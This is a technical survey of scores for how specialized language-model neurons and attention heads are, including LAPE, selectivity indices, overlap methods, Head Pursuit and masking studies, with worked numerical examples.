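Suppose ablation effects on four tasks give the profiles below, with the baseline already subtracted.

| Component | Profile | Total effect | Selectivity index | Effective number | Participation ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| B | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |
| C | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
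| D | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| E | (5, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.38 |

All four scores place A at the specialist end and B at the generalist end, but they don't all rank C and E in the same order. E is more specialized than C by the selectivity index (0.67 against 0.50), but less specialized by the effective number of conditions (2.9 against 2.0), the participation ratio, and the Gini index.

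The reason is that the selectivity index depends only on the share that goes to the top condition. For non-negative responses it is equal to

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{K\,p_{\max}-1}{(K-2)\,p_{\max}+1}$$

E's top share is five eighths and C's is one half, so E scores higher however the remaining response is distributed. A component with the profile (5, 3, 0, 0), whose effective number is 1.9, would get the same index as E, although it responds to two tasks and E responds to four.

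The effective number counts E's three weak responses, each one eighth of the total. Raising $q$ gives them less weight. At $q=3$ both components have an effective number of exactly 2.0, and above that E looks narrower. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on how much weak responses should count. The effective number describes E better if E really does contribute at least a little to all four tasks, but the selectivity index is more accurate if the 1s are background that was never subtracted.

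Tau, the score that Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi preferred for genes, also depends only on the top share once the number of conditions is fixed:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k\left(1-\frac{r_k}{r_{\max}}\right)=\frac{K-1/p_{\max}}{K-1}$$

Tau and the selectivity index always rank components in the same order of narrowness, but their values differ. In data on 27 tissues, genes with a tau between 0.85 and 0.95 had a top share of only 0.2 to 0.43. A score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

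Another approach is to count the conditions needed to reach a fixed share of the response. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) built such an index for image networks from the images that activate each neuron most. The count is easy to understand, but it depends on the threshold. At 60% of the response, the count is one task for E and two for C. At 90%, it is all four tasks for E and still two for C.

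### Why a score needs a size beside it

A and D tie on every score in the table, yet removing A degrades the model's performance forty times as much as removing D. They tie because the scores are normalized, which is deliberate for many purposes. One of Hurley and Rickard's tests requires a score to stay the same when every entry is multiplied by the same number, so that loud and quiet signals with the same shape score equally. Any score that passes this test cannot distinguish A from D.

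Components like D may be very common. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scores the heads of Llama3.1-8B-instruct for importance in eight cognitive functions, and fewer than 7% have scores above 0.001. Normalizing the profiles of the other heads would turn tiny differences between near-zero scores into large differences in share. Many of those heads could then look like specialists, and their apparent specialties might change with a new sample of prompts.

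The simplest remedy is to report the total or mean effect next to the shape, and to leave the shape blank when the effect is too small to distinguish from noise. Multiplying shape and size into a single number would recreate the original problem in another form, because a moderately narrow component with a large effect could get the same score as a very narrow component with a small one.

### Negative effects

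Ablating a component sometimes improves performance, which makes its effect negative. Suppose a component's effects on four tasks are (4, −2, 0, 0), so it helps on one task and hurts another. The total is 2, so the "shares" are 2 and −1, and entropy is undefined because −1 has no real logarithm. The selectivity index is 1.4, above its intended maximum. The participation ratio is 0.2, which would mean that the component serves a fifth of a condition. If the effects sum to zero, the normalized profile is undefined.

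Neuroscientists run into this problem when a cell's response falls below its resting level, and they handle it differently. *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* discards index values below 0 or above 2. For selectivity to the orientation of a visual pattern, this removed 2,534 values from a recording of 26,186 cells. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* shows values above 1 as 1 and values below −1 as −1. Discarding values loses the most strongly suppressed cells, and clipping them makes these cells look the same as cells that respond to only one stimulus.

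Taking absolute values makes the formulas work, and Hurley and Rickard's measures assume absolute values. But a head that helps with French and harms German would then get the same profile as a head that helps with both. Setting negative values to zero hides the harm. It is better to split the profile into helpful and harmful parts. The component above would have a helpful profile of (4, 0, 0, 0) with a total of 4 and a harmful profile of (0, 2, 0, 0) with a total of 2. Every formula works on each part.

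Such heads occur in language models. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) finds heads that contribute positively or negatively in English only, Hindi only, or both. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) separates harmful heads from idle ones. It multiplies each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and fits the gates twice, once with pressure to open them and once with pressure to close them. A helpful head's gate stays open both times, and a harmful head's gate stays closed. An idle head's gate opens or closes with the pressure because it doesn't affect performance on the task.

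A signed comparison doesn't require dividing by a total, but it covers only two sets of prompts at a time. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) subtracts a neuron's mean activation on other prompts from its mean activation on the target task, then divides by the neuron's standard deviation over all prompts. A negative score means the neuron is more active on average on the other prompts. The score measures preference for one task, so a breadth score would have to combine many such comparisons.

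### Comparing a score with chance

A component that responds rarely can look like a perfect specialist by accident. Suppose a neuron fires on just one of 40 prompts, ten from each of four tasks. Whichever prompt it is, the neuron's profile has a single non-zero entry, so its selectivity index and effective number are both 1. Shuffling the task labels never changes these scores, so they are no evidence of specialization. If the neuron fires on two prompts, both will belong to the same task 23% of the time by chance. With three prompts, the figure is just under 5%.

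Neuroscience papers use shuffles of this kind. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* shuffles trial labels 100 times to test whether cells prefer a direction of movement. *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons* instead finds each cell's preferred orientation on even-numbered trials and calculates the selectivity index on odd-numbered trials, so a cell with no preference has an expected index of 0. Using the same trials for both steps would bias the index upward.

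A researcher who tests every neuron needs a stricter threshold. With a 5% false-positive rate, more than 11,000 neurons in each of the models that Li and Subramani examined would pass the test even if none had a preference.

Other null baselines test for different things. *The Expert Strikes Back* simulates an expert that receives the same number of tokens, drawn at random from its layer, to show how high the score can get from small samples alone. Abedsoltan and colleagues gave neurons random weight directions and found that almost none met their threshold for specialization. Dravid and colleagues ran their matching procedure on untrained networks and found few shared neurons, whose number did not grow consistently with model size. This suggests that training, not just the larger number of candidates to match, produced the growth with size in trained networks.

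None of these tests shows whether components fall into distinct kinds. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes a way to test this, which treats each neuron's profile as a point in a space with one axis per condition. Researchers compare the cloud of points with a single cloud spread equally in all directions, and look for clusters only if the two differ significantly. Ostojic and Fusi place real populations on a range from random mixtures of responses to pure selectivity, with partly organized groups in between.

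### How the choice of conditions moves the score

Component A responds only to the first of four tasks, so it scores as a perfect specialist. Suppose that task is translation into French, and a researcher replaces it with three near-copies: translating news, fiction and emails into French. A responds with 8 to each, so its profile is now (8, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0). Its effective number rises from 1 to 3 and its selectivity index falls from 1.00 to 0.43, although the component hasn't changed.

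Splitting the fourth task into three has a different effect.

| Component | New profile | Selectivity index, before and after | Effective number, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| C | (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50, 0.67 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| E | (5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.67, 0.67 | 2.9, 4.5 |

C now ties with E on selectivity because the added zeros lower the mean of C's other responses. E seems much broader by effective number because its weak response to one task is now counted three times.

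The number of conditions matters even when their balance stays the same. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that Hill numbers satisfy the replication principle, so a component's effective number doubles if it serves a second, separate set of conditions in the same way as the first. Hurley and Rickard instead require that duplicating a whole profile leave its score unchanged. The Gini index meets this requirement, and so does the effective number divided by $K$. Dividing by $K$ also makes it possible to compare studies with different numbers of conditions, but it does not correct for an uneven choice of tasks.

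Ecologists have a correction for near-copies. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) states the rule that merging two identical species should leave the diversity of a population unchanged, and *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes an effective number that takes the similarity between types into account. If $Z_{kj}$ is the similarity between conditions $k$ and $j$, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the version based on entropy is

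$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}^{Z}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln\sum_j Z_{kj}\,p_j\Big)$$

This correction gives A a score of 1 again when its French task appears three times, but it does not fully solve the problem for response profiles. If the researcher splits E's first task into three, the profile becomes (5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1) and the score falls from 2.9 to 1.9. The correction adds the three 5s together, which is right for animals of one species but wrong for repeated measurements of one response. Averaging near-copies before normalizing restores the original profile. The researcher still has to decide which conditions are similar enough to average, as *RouterInterp* does when it groups features by meaning before counting them.

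The gene data show how large these effects can be. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi compared scores based on 27 human tissues with scores based on 1,000 random sets of five. The average correlation was above 0.4 for tau, Gini and the entropy-based score, but negative for a score based on standard deviations from the mean. The sets that agreed best with the full data all contained testis, the tissue with the most specific genes. The two researchers also point out that when a dataset includes closely related tissues, such as several parts of the brain, fewer genes will count as specific if a gene must be active in only one tissue to qualify.

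A score can also miss a specialist if the tests leave out the condition it serves. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* finds some heads that have no effect on either English or Hindi, and suggests that they might serve a language it did not test, such as Japanese. Such a head would have a total effect near zero on the tested languages but could turn out to be a strong specialist if more languages were tested.

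Describing a component's place on the continuum therefore takes at least two numbers, one for shape and one for size, and a list of the conditions they were measured over. Over the original four tasks, A and D both have an effective number of 1.0, but A's total effect is 8 and D's is 0.2. For a component like E, whose rank depends on how heavily the score weights weak responses, the full profile is more informative than any single score, and with only four tasks it takes little more space.

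## Graded scores applied to neurons and to attention heads

A widely used score for neurons, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), applies the entropy formula to the rates at which a neuron is active in different languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) named it in *Language-Specific Neurons*.

### How often a neuron is active

1. Run the model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. For each neuron, record the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. This gives a rate $r_k$ for each language $k$.
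2. Turn the rates into shares $p_k$ and compute their entropy, $\mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$.
3. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then drop any whose rate stays below a threshold in every language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which is 0.515 in the version of LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters. A remaining neuron counts as specific to each language in which its rate exceeds the threshold.

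The invented neurons below show what the procedure picks out, supposing that the entropy cut-off falls at 1.0 and the rate threshold at 0.5.

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | English | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.57 | Specific to French |
| Q | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.57 | Rejected, too rarely active |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.88 | Specific to French and Spanish |
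| S | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 | Rejected, entropy at its maximum |
| T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.17 | Rejected, entropy too high |

P and Q have the same entropy, so only the rate threshold separates them. A high rate alone doesn't identify language-specific neurons either. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also collects neurons that stay active throughout every sentence in a language, and finds a large set with much overlap between languages.

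A neuron that serves several languages can still count as "language-specific", as R illustrates and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. That paper applies the same entropy score to sparse-autoencoder features. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, but their counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron belonged to 1.5 languages on average. English had only 836 neurons, while each of the other languages had about 5,000 to 6,000. They suspect that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data.

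In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, ablating one language's selected neurons (setting them to zero) mainly hurt the model's predictions in that language. A variant of the score that used average activation instead of activation rates separated the languages less well, and ablating the neurons it selected for Indonesian also damaged Spanish. GPT-4 rated the largest model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Ablating the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese rating from 4.30 to 2.46, while ablating randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Ablating the French neurons lowered the French rating from 4.19 to 2.50, but also the Spanish rating from 3.51 to 2.29.

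The selected set depends heavily on the two cut-offs, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes after applying the method to programming languages. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) avoids the 1% cut by using the scores to look for broad trends.

### From seven languages to 21, and to cultures

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) computed LAPE over 21 languages in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. Languages with non-Latin scripts had more neurons and shared few with Latin-script languages. Chinese had 681, Hindi 781 and Tibetan 1,492, compared with roughly 380 for Swedish.

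Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems need dedicated neurons. The choice of languages may also explain part of the difference, because six of the 21 are Germanic. A neuron equally active for those six and inactive for the other 15 has an entropy of 1.79, whereas a neuron active only for Tibetan has an entropy of 0. Picking the lowest scores therefore favours languages with no close relatives in the sample. Script could also matter in its own right. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to neurons and to sparse-autoencoder features, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

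In another experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer simple questions in a different language from the one they were asked in. They switched off the neurons for the input language and added the target language's average activations to its neurons. This worked 42% of the time with the lowest-entropy 1% of neurons and 55% with the lowest 5%. Neurons outside the usual 1% cut-off therefore seem to carry useful information about language, as one would expect if specificity declines gradually.

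Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured specialization across cultures instead of languages. They fed four models text from six cultural groups, including proverbs, poetry and survey answers about values, and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy across cultures. They then excluded from each culture's set the neurons that LAPE had assigned to the associated language. On average, 56.7% remained, and they call these pure culture neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating these caused about 76% of the damage that ablating all the culture neurons did.

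The word "pure" is too strong, since the subtraction removes only neurons that made the 1% cut for language. A neuron that just missed that cut would count as purely cultural. A neuron that responds to German poetry as a type of text might also count, because the language scores came from Wikipedia. Namazifard and Galke also report that no pure culture neuron was shared by all six cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But the selection rule would have excluded any neuron equally active in all six, because it would have the maximum entropy.

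### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero. In many recent models a neuron's activation can also be slightly negative, and a negative value still changes what the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* therefore compares the full range of activations. If $f_k(v)$ is the density of a neuron's activation values in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is

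$$O_{kk'}=\int \min\big(f_k(v),\,f_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between any language in one group and any in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is low enough, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group, which may contain one language or several.

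Neuron S in the table is always active, but the overlap method can still select it as a French neuron if its activations are much higher on French than on anything else. T is active on 95% of tokens in three languages and 5% in English. Its English distribution can overlap with each of the others by at most 0.10, so T has a good chance of being selected as an English neuron. P is a weaker candidate than under LAPE because it is inactive on 40% of French tokens and 96% of Spanish ones, so its French and Spanish distributions can overlap by as much as 0.44.

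LAPE measures how concentrated a neuron's activity is, while overlap measures how clearly the neuron's value separates some languages from the rest. T is therefore a generalist by LAPE, because it responds to three of the four languages, but closely tied to English by overlap.

For the seven languages Tang and colleagues chose, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and the overlap method selected 2,972 single-language neurons. Only 989 were in both sets. To measure the neurons' effect, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and recorded how much worse the model predicted text in the neuron's own language.

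| Neurons selected by | Number | Average rise in loss, own language | Average rise in loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Both | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Overlap only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

Low entropy alone is thus a weaker sign of a language-specific effect than low overlap alone, and the neurons that meet both criteria have the most selective effect. The researchers also tested whether the overlap method does well only because it picks neurons whose values the replacement shifts a long way. Shifting randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss on the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the single-language neurons.

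LAPE's entropy score misses some important neurons, most clearly for English. Replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons caused no measurable damage to English, whereas doing the same to the overlap method's English neurons raised the loss by 1.47 on Wikipedia text. Between 63% and 72% of the overlap method's neurons had a negative average activation on English, so their activation rates revealed little about their link with the language. The two sets of neurons also had different functions. Intervening on the overlap method's neurons switched the output from English to another language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for LAPE's. LAPE's neurons were better for switching into English, at 97% compared with 71%. The small number of English neurons in LLaMA-2 may partly have the same cause, though no one has run this comparison on that model.

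The overlap method is also limited in that it found almost no neurons specific to Chinese, because 93.3% of the neurons it linked to Chinese were also linked to other languages. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

Another problem with LAPE is that it measures only a neuron's gate. In these models, a neuron multiplies its gate by a second value and sends on the product. But the product is positive about half the time in every language, so activation rates based on it hardly differ between languages. Selecting neurons by the product instead of the gate lowered the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in the others from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the overlap method.

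### Giving the response a unit

An entropy of 0.57 is not enough to determine whether another sample of text would identify the same neurons, or how large a response is relative to that neuron's usual responses. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) addresses both problems in a study of how OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, represents Python constructs.

For a `for` loop, he generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains loops, with variable names, nesting and nearby code drawn at the rates found in real Python files. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. If $x_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at the word "for", the neuron's entry in the profile is

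$$c_j=\operatorname{mean}_{A}\!\left[\frac{x_j-\mu_{j}}{\sigma_{j}}\right]-\operatorname{mean}_{B}\!\left[\frac{x_j-\mu_{j}}{\sigma_{j}}\right]$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the neuron's average and standard deviation in set C, measured at the same kind of position. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to the loop is two standard deviations above its average response to the word in other roles. Wilam distinguishes 20 kinds of position, based on token type and distance into the prompt.

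Wilam expresses the difference between any two whole profiles in multiples of a second unit, the noise level. To measure it, he draws the prompts twice, keeping the same eight basic patterns for each construct but changing the code around them. The distance between the two resulting profiles is $d=\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, where $\cos\theta$ is their cosine similarity. The median similarity was 0.986, which makes $d$ about 0.17.

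These profiles also run in the opposite direction from a response profile, each covering one construct across all 147,456 neurons. The score Wilam computes from a profile is the share of the squared response that comes from the top 5% of neurons, so it measures how few neurons carry the construct, not how specialized any one neuron is. Wilam calls this top 5% the construct's carrier set, and one can measure a neuron's breadth by counting the carrier sets it belongs to. With 169 constructs, the average neuron belongs to about eight. Neurons that belong to many sets carried the `for` loop at up to five times the rate expected if its carriers were spread evenly, so many of the strongest responses to this construct came from relatively broad neurons.

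The method can also separate uses of one word. The carrier sets of `for` in a loop and in a list comprehension (a compact way of building a list) overlapped by about 25%. Two random sets would overlap by 5%, and two draws of the same construct overlapped by 87%. Ablation also supports the selection. For 16 constructs whose grammar fixes what comes next, zeroing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing random neurons did.

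The results still depend on choices about the prompts. Changing the mix of surrounding code moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, more than drawing new prompts did. Using fewer kinds of position also changed which neurons made the list. Wilam acknowledges that $d$ is too small to serve as a full margin of error, because both draws share the same basic patterns. He has so far run the method on only one model. The method's main advantage over LAPE is that readers can see how much the results depend on these choices.

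### What a head writes

An attention head's output is a vector, so activation rates and standard deviations can't be applied to heads directly. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) scores heads by how well words from one subject area can account for that vector.

1. Run the model on many prompts and store the head's outputs as rows of a matrix $H$.
2. List words for a concept, such as country names. Each has a direction in the model's final matrix, and these directions form the concept's dictionary, $D_C$.
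3. Find the dictionary direction that best matches $H$ across all prompts, and fit the outputs to it. Then find the direction that best matches what is left over, refit using all the directions chosen so far, and repeat, typically 50 times.
4. Compute the share of the head's variance that the fitted directions explain.

If $H$ is centred on its average and $W$ holds the fitted weights, the score is

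$$s_C=1-\frac{\lVert H-WD_C\rVert^2}{\lVert H\rVert^2}$$

Running the same search on the whole vocabulary gives a description of the head. In Mistral-7B, the top five words for one head in layer 25 were all months. The words for a head in layer 18 were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", a group the researchers label "politics".

The country score was tested on trivia questions by reversing the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on questions with a country as the answer, while performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler score, their average support for country names, affected both kinds of question equally. Fitting the outputs jointly across prompts therefore identified heads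 that were more specific to countries.

In a second test, Basile and colleagues reversed 32 heads that scored highly for toxic words. The number of toxic responses fell to 66% of its original level on one set of prompts and 49% on another. When they reversed random heads, the figures were 113% and 95%. The method also worked in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that handles images and text. Reversing 16 heads almost eliminated colour words from its captions, which kept over 80% of their original quality score. Multiplying the output of 32 heads by five increased the number of words for the chosen concept by more than 60%.

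Reversing a head's output changes the residual stream by twice as much as removing it. Some of the damage may therefore come from the reversed signal rather than from the loss of the head's usual contribution.

The score also compares heads on a single concept, but measuring a head's breadth requires comparing its scores across concepts. A head that ranks first for countries might also rank first for nationalities and languages. Scoring each head on many dictionaries would give a response profile, but a longer word list can explain more variance simply because it offers more directions to choose from. A fair comparison would need a baseline, such as random word lists of the same length. Because $s_C$ is a share, it should also be reported with a measure of absolute size.

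### Where a head attends

Attention entropy, the usual measure of sharpness, is much cheaper to compute:

$$E_i=-\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

*RADAR* averages this entropy over all heads to get $\bar E$, and defines its head specialization score as $1-\bar E/3$. It also uses $1/\bar E$ as a measure of factual recall and $\bar E/3$ as a measure of reasoning, so these three features contain the same information under different names. A classifier using them and over 30 other features correctly labeled 93 of 100 prompts as recall or reasoning. The entropy may well have helped, because it describes how the model handles a particular prompt, but that wouldn't show that recall uses heads reserved for recall.

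The sum in the formula runs over positions in one context, whereas a measure of breadth has to compare results across conditions. The heads in Qwen3-0.6B that stayed sharp on all eleven tasks were one sign of this difference. A head can also attend broadly but be useful on only one kind of text. Suppose a head works only on French, where it gathers information evenly from 20 tokens. On other text it puts all its attention on the first token, as heads often do when they have no relevant information to add, and writes almost nothing. Its entropy is 3.0 on French and 0 elsewhere. With RADAR's usual threshold of 1.5, it would count as specialized on every language except French, the only language it works on.

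Entropy also doesn't measure what the head copies. Attention to a token has little effect if the head's value-output part produces a very small vector from it. A change in entropy between conditions can suggest that a head behaves differently, but measuring breadth requires estimating what the head contributes in each condition.

### What masking a head costs

Masking, a form of ablation that sets a head's output to zero, provides such an estimate. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* masked heads one at a time in about a dozen of the last layers of Aya-23-8B. With each head masked, the model answered 500 reading-comprehension questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi, and GPT-3.5-Turbo marked the answers. The study labels each head by which of the two languages it affects, if any.

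Matching the questions prevents differences in subject matter from looking like differences in language. But the study reports no random baseline or significance test, and a few changed answers can be enough to give a head a label. If masking a head flips ten answers at random, the net change will typically be about three, or 0.6 percentage points.

One of the study's examples suggests that this concern is real. For a question about uranium, masking any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, changed the correct answer to the same wrong one. The eight heads might all help answer the question, but it is at least as likely that the model was already close to giving the wrong answer and that many small disturbances could change its output. The model was also compressed to 4-bit weights, which may make such borderline cases more common.

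The masking study also didn't test the lower layers, which limits its conclusion. *Focusing on Language* (2025) had already used gradients instead of masking to estimate the importance of every head in Aya-23-8B for ten languages, including English and Hindi. Most heads contributed little to any given language, and the important ones were mostly in the lower layers.

Masking random heads can also lower accuracy much more in one language than in another. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) masks 50 heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and measures accuracy on school mathematics problems. Masking random heads reduced accuracy from 73.2% to 67.2% in English, but from 48.0% to 14.0% in Swahili. A researcher who didn't know the heads were random could easily have called them Swahili heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, which find relevant information in the context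 and copy it, reduced accuracy to 20.8% in English and 4.0% in Swahili. That is 46 percentage points lower than with random heads masked in English, but only 10 points lower in Swahili. A language profile built from masking therefore needs a separate random baseline for each language.

### What a head requires that a neuron does not

A neuron is easier to profile than a head because its activation is one number, computed from a single position, and zero is a reasonable dividing line between active and inactive. A head has no equivalent dividing line because its attention weights always add up to one, even when its output isn't useful. To apply a score like LAPE to heads, a researcher would first have to define "active", for example by setting a minimum length for the output vector.

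Inputs for a head are also harder to sample, because a head responds to a whole context. An induction head can act only when something in the text repeats. If the texts in one language contain more repetition, the head will appear specialized for that language. Tokenization could have this effect even when the content is the same, since models often split Hindi into more, smaller pieces than English, and small pieces are more likely to recur. One solution is to measure the head only at positions where an earlier match exists.

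An attention head's output has both a size and a direction. Each head in Mistral-7B can write in up to 128 independent directions. If a head writes month names in calendars and country names in geography texts, its outputs could be equally large in both, and a profile based on size alone would show no difference between them. The dictionaries in Head Pursuit can be used to distinguish these outputs, but they don't show why the head attended to the tokens it copied from.

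The query-key part of an attention head determines where the head reads from, and it needs its own profile. A previous-token head always reads from the same relative position but can write information about any token in the vocabulary, so a single score would have to combine a narrow reading pattern with a broad range of outputs.

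## The view that a single component has no fixed place

The third view is that a head or neuron is the wrong unit to measure. A previous-token head needs two profiles, one for where it reads and one for what it writes, but on this view no number of profiles would be enough. The architecture sets the boundaries of heads and neurons, and training doesn't force each function to fit inside a single one. A function may take up part of a head or parts of several, and the heads that carry it may change with the input. If this is right, a role label names only one of the things a head does, and a score midway between specialist and generalist may not describe any of them.

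*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that the long list of head types that researchers have named doesn't explain how the types are related or how one develops from another. A head with several behaviours would also belong under several labels. A graded score avoids crude categories, but it also has trouble placing heads that do several things.

### How narrow behaviours produce a middling score

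The argument starts from superposition, in which a model stores features in overlapping, nearly orthogonal directions. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that a model can do this because only a small fraction of the features are active at a time. In small artificial models, superposition appears abruptly once features become rare enough. Heads might share their work in a similar way, since two behaviours that are seldom needed on the same text would seldom interfere with each other in the same head.

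Suppose a model has three behaviours, one useful only for French, one only for code and one only for arithmetic. Each has an effect of 6, effects add up, and two heads carry all three. A third head performs one general operation that helps with French and, to a lesser degree, with code.

| Head | Contents | French | Code | Arithmetic | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of the French behaviour, half of the code behaviour | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.9 |
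| 2 | Half of the code behaviour, all of the arithmetic behaviour | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | One general operation | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1.9 |

All three heads look moderately broad, although the first two contain only narrow behaviours. Heads 1 and 3 have identical profiles, so no formula could tell them apart. The code behaviour is as narrow as possible, but a search for a head that specializes in code would miss it, because every head that carries it responds more strongly to something else.

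Researchers have good examples of one head with several behaviours. But in attention superposition, one behaviour is spread over several heads, and Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case of this in a real language model. As evidence, they would want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any single head but clear when several are viewed together.

Most heads divide their attention among several operations. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran Mistral-7B on 100 passages from four novels and sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads into twelve operations. These included reading the previous token, reading 17 to 64 tokens back, and reading the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Oskin excluded attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first in a text, that heads attend to when they contribute little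 to the output. Oskin classed one head as near-pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. In the median head, the largest operation accounted for only 23% of non-sink attention.

However, much of this diffuseness comes from how finely Oskin divided the operations. A head whose attention fades smoothly over the last 60 tokens falls into several bands, even if it does only one thing. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became near-pure, and all of them attend to nearby text.

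Some heads also kept their function from one sample to another. For each half of the novels, Oskin picked the 16 heads that best predicted the next token by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Thirteen heads were picked both times. This counts against the strongest form of the third view, but the test used only novels, so it doesn't show what the same heads do on code or dialogue.

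### The census of GPT-2 Small

A head's role includes what it writes as well as where it attends. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined what all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small write.

1. They joined the outputs of the twelve heads in each layer into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild it.
2. Each feature the autoencoder learned has a direction $d_i$ made up of twelve slices, one per head. They took the length of slice $d_{i,k}$ as a measure of how strongly head $k$ writes feature $i$, and computed the head's share:

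$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

3. For each head, they took the ten features with the highest share, looked at the text that activated them most, and judged whether the ten were related.

For 14 heads (9.7%), all ten features were closely related, so these heads were plausibly monosemantic. Another eight had only one or two exceptions. Four had features in exactly two categories, and the remaining 81.9% were polysemantic. The paper counts every head outside the group of 14 when it claims that over 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. If the eight with minor exceptions also count as monosemantic, the figure falls to about 85%.

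Kissane and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because one unrelated feature shows that a head has a second behaviour, while ten related features are only weak evidence that it has just one. But they concede that the autoencoder may have learned some spurious features, and that they may have missed patterns at other levels of abstraction. Either problem could make a head with one behaviour look polysemantic. The ranking also favours features that a head writes with little help from other heads, however rarely the model uses them. A head that does one thing nearly all the time could therefore be classed as polysemantic because of a few rare features.

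One head's top features suggested two tasks: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing the random-looking characters at the end of a web link. They checked this without the autoencoder by ablating every head in the same layer in turn on test sentences for each task. Removing this head did the most damage on both tasks. This confirms that the head has two uses, but a single operation could serve both.

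The count also depended on how broadly the annotator described a head's role. Head 10 in layer 5 had ten features that each tracked the topic of a passage and made related words more likely. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. Kissane and colleagues note that it could equally be called a monosemantic "context" head, and they describe the distinction as a spectrum. The census therefore supports the continuum view as well as the view that heads are the wrong unit.

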